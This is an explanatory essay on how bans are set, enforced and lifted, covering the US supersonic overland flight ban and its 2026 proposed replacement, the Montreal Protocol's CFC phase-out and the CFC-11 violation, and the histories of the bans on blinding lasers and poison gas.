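Opponents of the rule blame it for the absence of supersonic airliners. *CEI comments on enabling supersonic flight*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, calls the ban an unnecessary barrier to innovators. Those who disagree usually cite Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003.

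Concorde's record was poor for reasons unrelated to American law. It seated about 100 people and burned roughly a tonne of fuel per passenger on an Atlantic crossing, several times as much as a jumbo jet. It could not cross the Pacific without refuelling, and a return ticket between London and New York cost around $10,000 in its last years. In January 1973, two months before the FAA adopted its rule, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it. Pan Am complained of short range, small payload and high operating costs, although both airlines also knew the FAA had proposed a ban.

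Other facts about Concorde are weaker evidence. British Airways and Air France flew only fourteen of them, mostly over the Atlantic, but the American ban on supersonic flight over land contributed to both the small fleet and the choice of routes. From 1979 to 1980, Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas just below the speed of sound, but stopped after attracting few passengers. Those flights did not show how many people would have paid to make the trip at twice the speed.

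Ocean routes stayed open after Concorde retired, but no company has put a successor into service on them, which makes it hard to blame the ban alone for the lack of supersonic airliners. But the failure of Concorde, a loud aircraft designed in the 1960s, is weak evidence about quieter and more economical designs that manufacturers had no reason to attempt. The FAA says it has issued only four permits for supersonic test flights. The first went to the rocket-powered SpaceShipOne in 2003, thirty years after the ban began. The others went to the business-jet maker Gulfstream in 2010, to Boom Supersonic in 2024 and to Hermeus, for an unmanned aircraft, in 2026. So few permits could mean that the ban discouraged research or that few companies were interested.

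Most likely, the ban held back work on quiet supersonic aircraft, and fuel costs would have kept the market small even without it. The size of that market is unknown. In its analysis of repeal, the FAA estimates only the paperwork savings, about $2.4 million over five years, and lists future routes, fares and revenues among the things it cannot estimate.

Besides the speed limit, another legal obstacle was the lack of final takeoff and landing noise limits for new supersonic aircraft. The FAA proposed limits in 1990, withdrew them in 1994, and proposed different ones in 2020 that it never made final. Even if the current proposal takes effect, the FAA does not expect a manufacturer to apply for approval of a new airliner until the agency has settled the noise limits.

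### The proposed replacement

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard. The order gave the agency 180 days, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. The FAA announced its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months after that deadline. Under the proposal, civil aircraft could fly supersonically over land if the boom on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a tenth of the typical boom near the flight path in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City tests. The operator would have to show the FAA that it could stay within the limit and then follow any conditions the agency set.

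Operators would at first comply by using an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so an aircraft can fly slightly faster than the speed of sound at its own altitude but slower than the speed of sound near the ground. Its shock waves then bend upward before they reach the surface. In 2016, NASA described successful tests in which only a low rumble, about as loud as street noise, reached the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the effect on 10 February 2025 with the XB-1, a small prototype for its planned airliner, the Overture. The XB-1 flew under a special permit, so an exemption to the ban helped produce the evidence for repealing it.

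Complying this way requires good weather data and a computer model that calculates the fastest safe speed for each part of the route. Pilots would still follow a speed limit, but the limit would change with the weather. Once checked against measurements on the ground, the model can do what no cockpit instrument could in 1973.

The FAA acknowledges that it still lacks data on how much boom people will tolerate. It chose 0.11 because measurements indicated that no audible boom remained at that level. The proposal would therefore benefit only aircraft whose boom cannot be heard on the ground. NASA's X-59, which AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) shows on a test flight in March 2026, is shaped to reduce the boom to a thump, but it would not benefit if the thump exceeded the limit. NASA plans to use the aircraft to study how communities react and to help regulators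 find an acceptable level, a question left unresolved after Oklahoma City. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, does not expect to finish its own standard for quiet booms until 2031.

Any higher limit would also need a better measure of annoyance. The proposed limit is a pressure reading that doesn't account for loudness or human reaction, according to Aerospace America. In 1973 the FAA objected that industry had offered no evidence that overpressure was the right index of annoyance. Dunning and Bain had made a related point about Oklahoma City, where one type of fighter made an especially sharp-sounding boom. The objection matters little when the boom is almost absent, but it would matter a great deal for an aircraft like the X-59.

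The public comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described the rule as pending on 25 August. The 1973 ban stays in force until a final rule takes effect. The president's order also requires permanent noise standards for takeoff, landing and sonic booms by June 2027.

The ban outlived one of its reasons but not another. The FAA still doesn't know what people would accept. But predicting and controlling a boom had become easier by 2016 at the latest, when NASA published its results, so by 2026 a rule allowing flights with no boom was about ten years overdue. The ban may also have delayed those results by discouraging private research. The FAA agreed in 1973 that it should lift any restriction shown to be unnecessary, but it set no date or procedure for doing so. The recombinant DNA guidelines, by contrast, promised a yearly review from the start and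 gained a formal procedure for changes in 1978. The permanent supersonic standard is supposed to include a process for periodic review.

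## Replacing the banned product: CFCs

The American speed limit of 1973 gave aircraft makers little reason to build anything quieter. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, set a shrinking limit on a group of chemicals that included CFCs and left companies to find replacements. By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations office. Barnett and colleagues could call this an easy case, since they make an exception for technologies that have a good, cheap substitute. But several of the main uses of CFCs had no such substitute on the market in 1987.

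### How CFCs destroy ozone

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for General Motors in 1928. They wanted a non-flammable, non-toxic refrigerant to replace the hazardous ammonia and sulphur dioxide in existing refrigerators. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards. By 1986 world production exceeded a million tonnes a year.

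CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the ozone layer, 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then go through a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃). In the second, it releases that atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, so losing it raises people's risk of the disease.

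The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, when they had a mechanism but no measured loss. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* uses climate models to estimate that modern instruments could have detected the damage as early as 1957. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. Loss is worst over Antarctica because winter winds trap very cold air there, and clouds that form in this air convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone. Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

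### A schedule that members could tighten

The original treaty, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), was modest. It required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level and later halve it. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It therefore limited new supply, and people could keep the refrigerators they already had.

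Each country must normally ratify a change to a treaty. Under the protocol, member governments can instead tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by voting for an "adjustment" at one of their meetings. An adjustment binds every member, including any that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Members adopted the first one in London on 29 June 1990, and it was in force by 7 March 1991.

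| Version | Required cuts in industrialised countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Original text, 1987 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London adjustment, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

In five years, a promise to halve consumption became a ban. The treaty requires members to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists and engineers, so new evidence regularly reaches people who can act on it. But adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

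### Exemptions, delays and money

The ban exempts uses that members agree are essential. A government must show that the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no feasible alternative exists. Asthma inhalers were the main example, and members kept approving CFCs for them into the 2010s. One of the clearer losses from the phase-out fell on patients in the United States, who had no say in it. The country withdrew CFC inhalers of albuterol, a common asthma drug, at the end of 2008, and patients had to buy newer branded versions. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that the average out-of-pocket cost among privately insured patients rose from $13.60 per prescription in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, while use fell only slightly.

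Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. Their ban on CFCs took effect in 2010, and until then factories in rich countries could keep making limited amounts to supply them.

In 1990 members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. The treaty states that poorer members' ability to comply depends on this money. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was set up.

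The fund now pays mostly for replacing later generations of chemicals, and the two sides still argue over its size. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, although it is less than 60 percent of the panel's lowest figure.

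### Why staying out stopped paying

Any country that stayed outside the treaty could benefit from the ozone layer that others protected while still using cheap CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explains how the treaty overcame this problem. He starts from a 1988 US government estimate that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, the estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion. Rich countries therefore had strong reasons to act whatever others did. Countries with younger refrigeration industries and less money to spend on distant health gains had much weaker reasons.

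Trade limits gave those countries a reason to join. Under the original rules, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They then had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and members that had not objected to the list had to stop importing those products from non-members. Non-members could avoid the import bans by proving that they followed the treaty's rules.

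An invented example shows how the limits work. A country makes a million refrigerators a year and exports 300,000 of them at a profit of $20 each. If it joins the treaty, it must use a substitute that adds $10 to the cost of every refrigerator. Its factories absorb the cost, so joining costs $10 million a year. If it stays out, it saves that money but loses its profit on any refrigerator that a member country would have bought. The table shows its net annual gain from staying out, ignoring any health benefit.

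| Share of its exports that members refuse | Profit lost | Gain from staying out if the substitute adds $10 | Gain if the substitute adds $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $4 million |
| Half | $3 million | $7 million | $1 million |
| All | $6 million | $4 million | −$2 million |

A country loses by staying out only when trade limits and cheaper technology are combined (bottom right corner). With either one alone, it still comes out $4 million ahead. The two also reinforce each other. Each new member closes another market to countries outside and adds customers for the substitute, which helps producers lower its price. This gives the next country more reason to join.

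Trade restrictions put little pressure on countries to join a treaty with few members, because losing those members as buyers does little damage. Barrett concludes that a treaty with such restrictions has two stable outcomes, in which either almost every country joins or hardly any do. Negotiators ensured that the first members would be a large market by delaying the protocol's entry into force until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

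A threat to cut off trade also hurts whoever carries it out, so outsiders may not believe it. Barrett argues that this threat was credible because, without trade limits, production could have moved to non-members, cancelling the environmental gain and taking members' jobs with it. Duncan Brack, who studied the trade measures, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more, winning members or stopping industry from moving.

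Some evidence suggests that the trade limits worked. South Korea, a growing exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty usually attribute this to fear of losing export markets. But by then the fund was also attracting members, and because nearly every country joined, there are few holdouts to compare with those that did. Every UN member state has now ratified the protocol.

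In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s by more than the Montreal Protocol required, and suggested that the original text largely recorded what those countries would have done anyway. Their interpretation is reasonable for the first, weak schedule of cuts, but it is much less informative about the complete ban of 1996 or about poorer countries, whose limits had not yet begun.

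### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

If good replacements were already available in 1987, the treaty merely required companies to use them, and it offers little encouragement for banning anything harder to replace. The history of DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, provides evidence both for and against their availability. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs harmed people's health. It found some promising alternatives in the late 1970s, but wound the programme down around 1980, when the prospect of further American regulation faded. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

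DuPont knew which molecules to try as replacements but saw no point in developing them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. It was also slow to give up CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify a drastic cut. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

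James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), explain DuPont's support for an international treaty partly by its commercial interests. CFCs were an old commodity that many firms could make. Worldwide limits would open a market for new products in which DuPont had a lead, and would spare it from an American rule that didn't apply to foreign competitors. This account fits the timing of DuPont's research, though it doesn't exclude the company's stated reason, the new evidence.

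Eugénie Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, used data on patents and scientific articles to test whether the 1987 Montreal Protocol increased research on CFC substitutes. Because chemical research was already growing, she compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone, and that should have continued to follow the same trend if the treaty had no effect. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500 percent. Dugoua concludes that the agreements after Montreal triggered almost all of the research on substitutes.

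The comparison cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the alarm over the ozone hole, which scientists had reported only two years earlier. Companies might have expected national bans even without the treaty. Patents also measure effort, so a rise in patents need not mean an equal fall in cost. But an increase this large would be unlikely if companies had already developed finished substitutes.

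Distinguishing a known molecule from a usable product resolves part of the dispute. Chemists had known of HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, for decades. But before 1987 nobody had long-term toxicity results, a lubricant that worked with it in a compressor, or a cheap way to make it on a large scale. The treaty gave firms a reason to fill these gaps, and their progress made it easier for governments to agree to the stricter schedules of 1990 and 1992. In the version published in 2025, Dugoua uses this feedback to challenge the theory that countries sign environmental treaties only when the cost is already low.

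The best replacement was sometimes a different method. Electronics firms had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and some found they could change the soldering process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The Canadian company Northern Telecom said it spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million.

Other replacements were harder to find or brought new problems. Halon 1301 is a fire-extinguishing gas that contains bromine, which also destroys ozone. Industrialised countries had to stop making new halons in 1994. Airlines still carry Halon 1301 because nothing else works well enough, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Some of the first CFC substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Industrialised countries must end their remaining HCFC consumption by 2030. Hydrofluorocarbons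 (HFCs) such as HFC-134a do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to reduce HFCs in stages.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

The ban in rich countries left millions of American drivers with air conditioners that ran on CFC-12 and had to be altered to use another gas. The United States also taxed CFCs, at $5.35 a pound in 1995, several times the price of the gas in some other countries. Estimates of illegal imports into the United States in the mid-1990s ranged from about 10,000 to 20,000 tons a year. Even the higher estimate was under a tenth of the roughly 300,000 tonnes Americans had consumed legally in 1986.

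Exceptions in the treaty helped smugglers, who could divert CFCs made legally for developing countries. They could also label new CFCs as recycled, because recycled CFCs did not count towards the limits and customs officers could not easily tell the two apart.

Members responded in 1997 by agreeing to license their imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, including used and recycled ones. Russia, a large source of illegal gas, had failed to end production by the 1996 deadline. Other members restricted its exports and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. Licensing, the closures and the scrapping of older cars all reduced the illegal trade, but their separate effects are hard to measure.

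### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Each member must report its production, imports and exports every year, but a government can report only what it knows about or chooses to admit. The atmosphere supplies a second set of figures. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to blow insulating foam, has no significant natural source and disappears slowly, at roughly 2 percent a year. Scientists can therefore estimate emissions from a simple balance:

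emissions = change in the total amount in the air + amount destroyed during the year

If the air held 5 million tonnes and 100,000 tonnes broke down in a year, the total should fall by 100,000 tonnes. If it fell by only 50,000, new emissions must have added the other 50,000. Some emissions were normal even after production had ended, because old foam in buildings and refrigerators keeps leaking.

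Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown, so the real increase in emissions may have been as little as half that size. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to arrive together with other industrial pollutants, which suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

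*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Matt Rigby and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma take frequent air samples and detect plumes of pollution from the mainland, and the team used weather models to find where those plumes came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The source of the rest remained unknown, partly because much of the world's industry was too far from any station.

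The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The companies said it made better foam and was cheaper than the legal alternative, an HCFC whose supply the treaty was by then restricting. So a banned product returned when its substitute became scarce and expensive.

Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal producers. A second study led by Montzka, published in 2021, found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. The response took about a year once the discovery was public, but by then the violation had lasted around five years. The violation also left an additional 90,000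 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 stored, mostly in foam, and this will escape over decades.

The episode shows that independent measurement can expose a violation that no government has reported, if instruments are in the right places. But the monitoring network is shrinking. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned in September 2026 that scientists were losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November meeting, members discussed new stations in regions with few of them, but could not agree on terms for the host countries or on new measures against illegal trade. Measured levels of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product, still don't match what countries report, and the meeting only encouraged members to share their data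 voluntarily.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because weather has such a large influence. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons against an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of 25 million square kilometres during the peak season. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the South Pole. Its scientists estimate that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak level of around 2000.

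The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere is a better measure of the treaty's effect. Over Antarctica, the excess above the level before the ozone hole appeared has fallen by about a third since its peak, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because CFC-11 survives for about 50 years and CFC-12 for about a century. In the 2022 international assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

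An exception in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty doesn't limit chemicals that factories use entirely as feedstock (raw material for making other chemicals), because negotiators assumed that very little would escape and that production would decline. An April 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that feedstock use rose 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 percent of the material now leaks, compared with the expected 0.5 percent. By the study's estimate, recovery over the middle latitudes will take about seven years longer if that continues. The treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks at their 2025 meeting.

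## Banning weapons: blinding lasers, poison gas and submarines

Trade limits and air samples helped members of the Montreal Protocol enforce its ban on CFCs. Those tools are of little use against an enemy in wartime, when trade has already stopped and breaking a rule may win a battle. Governments have still tried to ban weapons many times. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, and twenty years later no member had broken the ban. In 1899 they banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, and in 1936 they reaffirmed that submarines must protect the crews of merchant ships. The gas ban collapsed in the First World War and the submarine rule in the Second.

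### How blinding lasers reached the negotiating table

A strong laser beam can burn the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and the damage is permanent. Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, which can injure eyes by accident. By the 1980s several countries were also developing portable lasers for use against sights, sensors or eyes.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995). It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and took part in the later negotiations.

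The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Laser and eye specialists studied how the beams cause injury. Doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law forbade the weapons, but most participants wanted a treaty rule. Governments were harder to persuade. Soldiers could aim these lasers precisely, so the usual argument about civilian deaths was weaker, and many officials doubted that the law should limit how badly an army may injure enemy soldiers. In 1994 the ICRC sent out a brochure whose cover showed men blinded by gas in the First World War.

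Public anger over landmines had led governments to plan a review of a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, and Sweden pressed them to consider lasers at the same conference. By January 1995, 25 countries supported adding a protocol on lasers to the treaty. Only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a protocol would create for ordinary military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit.

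In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The American army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto a rifle and could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) estimated the planned programme at about 2,500 units and $275 million. The group had published details of ten American laser weapon programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, about such weapons.

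On 31 August 1995 the United States approved a contract for the first fifty LCMS units. The next day Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations for a ban. Negotiators in Vienna settled the text on 5 October, the same day the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS programme. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser as well.

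When the protocol took effect in July 1998, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed on the battlefield. The Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reproduces the statement, which leaves out the 1899 ban on gas shells. The statement also needs qualifying because Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War.

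### What the protocol allows

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids members to use certain lasers or to transfer them to anyone. It does not restrict many other uses of lasers.

| Laser or activity | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind unaided eyes permanently | Members may not use or transfer it |
| Making or storing the same weapon | Allowed |
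| Rangefinder or targeting laser that blinds someone by accident | Allowed, but the state must take feasible precautions |
| Dazzler, which blinds only for a short time | Allowed |
| Laser aimed at someone using binoculars | Disputed |
| Laser that kills by burning | Not covered |

Delegates argued at length over the words "specifically designed". The French delegation took them to mean "exclusively designed", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The American delegation thought the words covered any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions. The ICRC urged delegates to write the American reading into the text, and they did.

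"Unaided" eyes include those with glasses or contact lenses, but not those behind binoculars or a gunsight. Human Rights Watch had objected to this distinction before the conference, because binoculars survive the beam and focus it on the user's retina. The protocol also exempts "incidental or collateral" blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption cannot excuse firing at a person with binoculars, since the injury is then direct and deliberate. The American army had described the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment, so the Pentagon went further than the text clearly required when it cancelled the system.

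Dazzlers remain the weakest point of the ban on blinding lasers because, as Doswald-Beck notes, any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that many new American dazzlers could be "blinding laser weapons in disguise".

Ten countries wanted to forbid production too. Four objected that this would require inspections, which the conference had no time to negotiate. An Austrian proposal that members consult each other over disputes also lapsed for lack of time. The protocol therefore has no way to verify that members are keeping the rule. Inspectors would have had little to look for anyway, since a member may lawfully build and store the weapon. Battlefield evidence could also be ambiguous, because one cannot tell from a burned retina whether the laser was a rangefinder or a weapon built to blind.

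### Why the ban held

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, called the prohibition by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. No member had violated it, and no country had used a blinding laser in armed conflict. Explanations differ over whether governments were ashamed to use these weapons or did not need them.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard law clinic in 2015, credits the ban's success to the law and the stigma it created. Governments had disagreed about whether the old rule against unnecessary suffering covered blinding, until the protocol settled the question. It suggests the stigma may also have influenced countries that never joined. The paper describes an appeal to self-interest too. The ICRC expected blinding lasers to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so terrorists and poor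 armies would soon have them. Its experts estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for twenty or thirty years at most. An army that expected to face these weapons therefore had a reason to support a ban, even if it felt no shame about using them.

The other explanation is that armies gave up very little. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, by some estimates, without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch concluded from its own interviews in 1995 that the weapons' military usefulness was very limited. Long-range guided weapons could already do most of the same jobs, and a soldier had to line up the laser exactly with a sniper's telescopic sight to hit the sniper through it. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Armies also kept the lasers they valued for measuring distance and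 guiding bombs. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that a dazzling laser can disable an enemy temporarily with much less suffering.

The laser's low military value made the ban easy to accept, but it does not explain why the United States changed its mind in the summer of 1995. The LCMS was as useful on 1 September as it had been on 31 August, when the government approved the contract. Since January, though, publicity and pressure from Congress had grown and a Chinese competitor had appeared. Some officers already had doubts. Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the American force covering the withdrawal from Somalia early that year, forbade his troops to dazzle people with experimental lasers. The campaign probably forced the decision, and the weapon's low value made it easy. If so, two decades of compliance are weak evidence about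 whether the ban would hold if an army needed the weapon.

Under the ban, an army may still kill enemy soldiers with a laser but may not deliberately blind them with one, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre". Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* disputes the ICRC's reasoning that blindness allows no recovery and no useful prosthetic. Treatments are improving, so a ban on one technology may rest on facts that go out of date. This objection concerns the ban's justification and does little to explain its success. In 1995 members promised to keep the blinding effects of lasers under review but set no date for doing so.

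### Is it a precedent for other weapons?

*Precedent for Preemption* proposed the protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof, a law professor, replied the same month. She combined her own study of past bans with one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, into a list of twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to work. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, another weapon can do the same job, armies have not yet adopted it, the rule is narrow and clear, and others can identify violations.

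Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. In Crootof's view, autonomous weapons clearly met only one, an active public campaign. They can react faster than a person and go where a person could not survive. Armies already used some, she wrote, and governments had not agreed on which existing systems a ban would cover. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target.

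Human Rights Watch had already conceded that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have. It argued that this made a ban more urgent, because the more powerful weapon could start an arms race and harm many more civilians. Crootof answered that the group had not considered how the weapons' greater potential would affect governments' willingness to give them up. She is right that a strong need for a ban does not make governments more likely to accept one.

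The memorandum has two better replies to Crootof. First, a weapon that spreads quickly threatens the countries that had it first, so they may want to ban it even if it is very effective. Second, the negotiators of 1995 protected useful lasers by defining the forbidden ones narrowly, and Human Rights Watch thinks others could do the same again. Whether they could depends on finding a definition as clear as the one for blinding lasers. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, thought a specific treaty unlikely in the immediate future, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. Crootof did want new rules, and preferred a framework treaty to which governments could add protocols on subjects such as accountability and the spread of the weapons.

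### Poison gas in two world wars

The ban on gas shells had sceptics from the start, including Alfred Mahan, an American naval captain. He remarked at the Hague conference of 1899 that people had always called new weapons barbarous and that armies had adopted them anyway (quoted in Watts, 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). Armies went on to use poison gas in the First World War.

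Scharre and Lamberth trace how the declaration broke down. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914. Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant that October and 18,000 tear gas shells in January 1915, with no effect on the enemy. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers. Britain and France protested that Germany had broken the law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles, which was true, but it had already fired gas shells too. British troops released chlorine from canisters at Loos a few months later, and before long both sides were firing gas shells without pretending to obey the rule.

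By the spring of 1915 every army wanted a way out of the stalemate, and nobody knew whether gas would provide it. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and false newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear. A government in that position has reason to break a ban, both because it may win the war before the other side can reply and because it may lose if it waits. Gas did not decide the war. The armies fired 66 million gas shells, but soldiers learned to protect themselves, and gas caused about 90,000 of the war's 17 million deaths.

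The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, however an army delivered them. Many governments joined on the condition that the ban would lapse if an enemy used gas against them. In the Second World War all the major powers had chemical weapons, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but they hardly used any in battle. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, but only against ports in enemy hands, because explosives would work better on the beaches.

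Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to the armies having learned that a first attack would win little and bring the same suffering in return. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. They think the treaty helped by marking this line but did not decide the outcome.

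Other cases also suggest that the threat of retaliation matters. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust but avoided using gas against armies that could retaliate in kind. Decades later, the Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad used gas on his own population. But fear of retaliation does not always prevent chemical warfare, since both sides used chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s.

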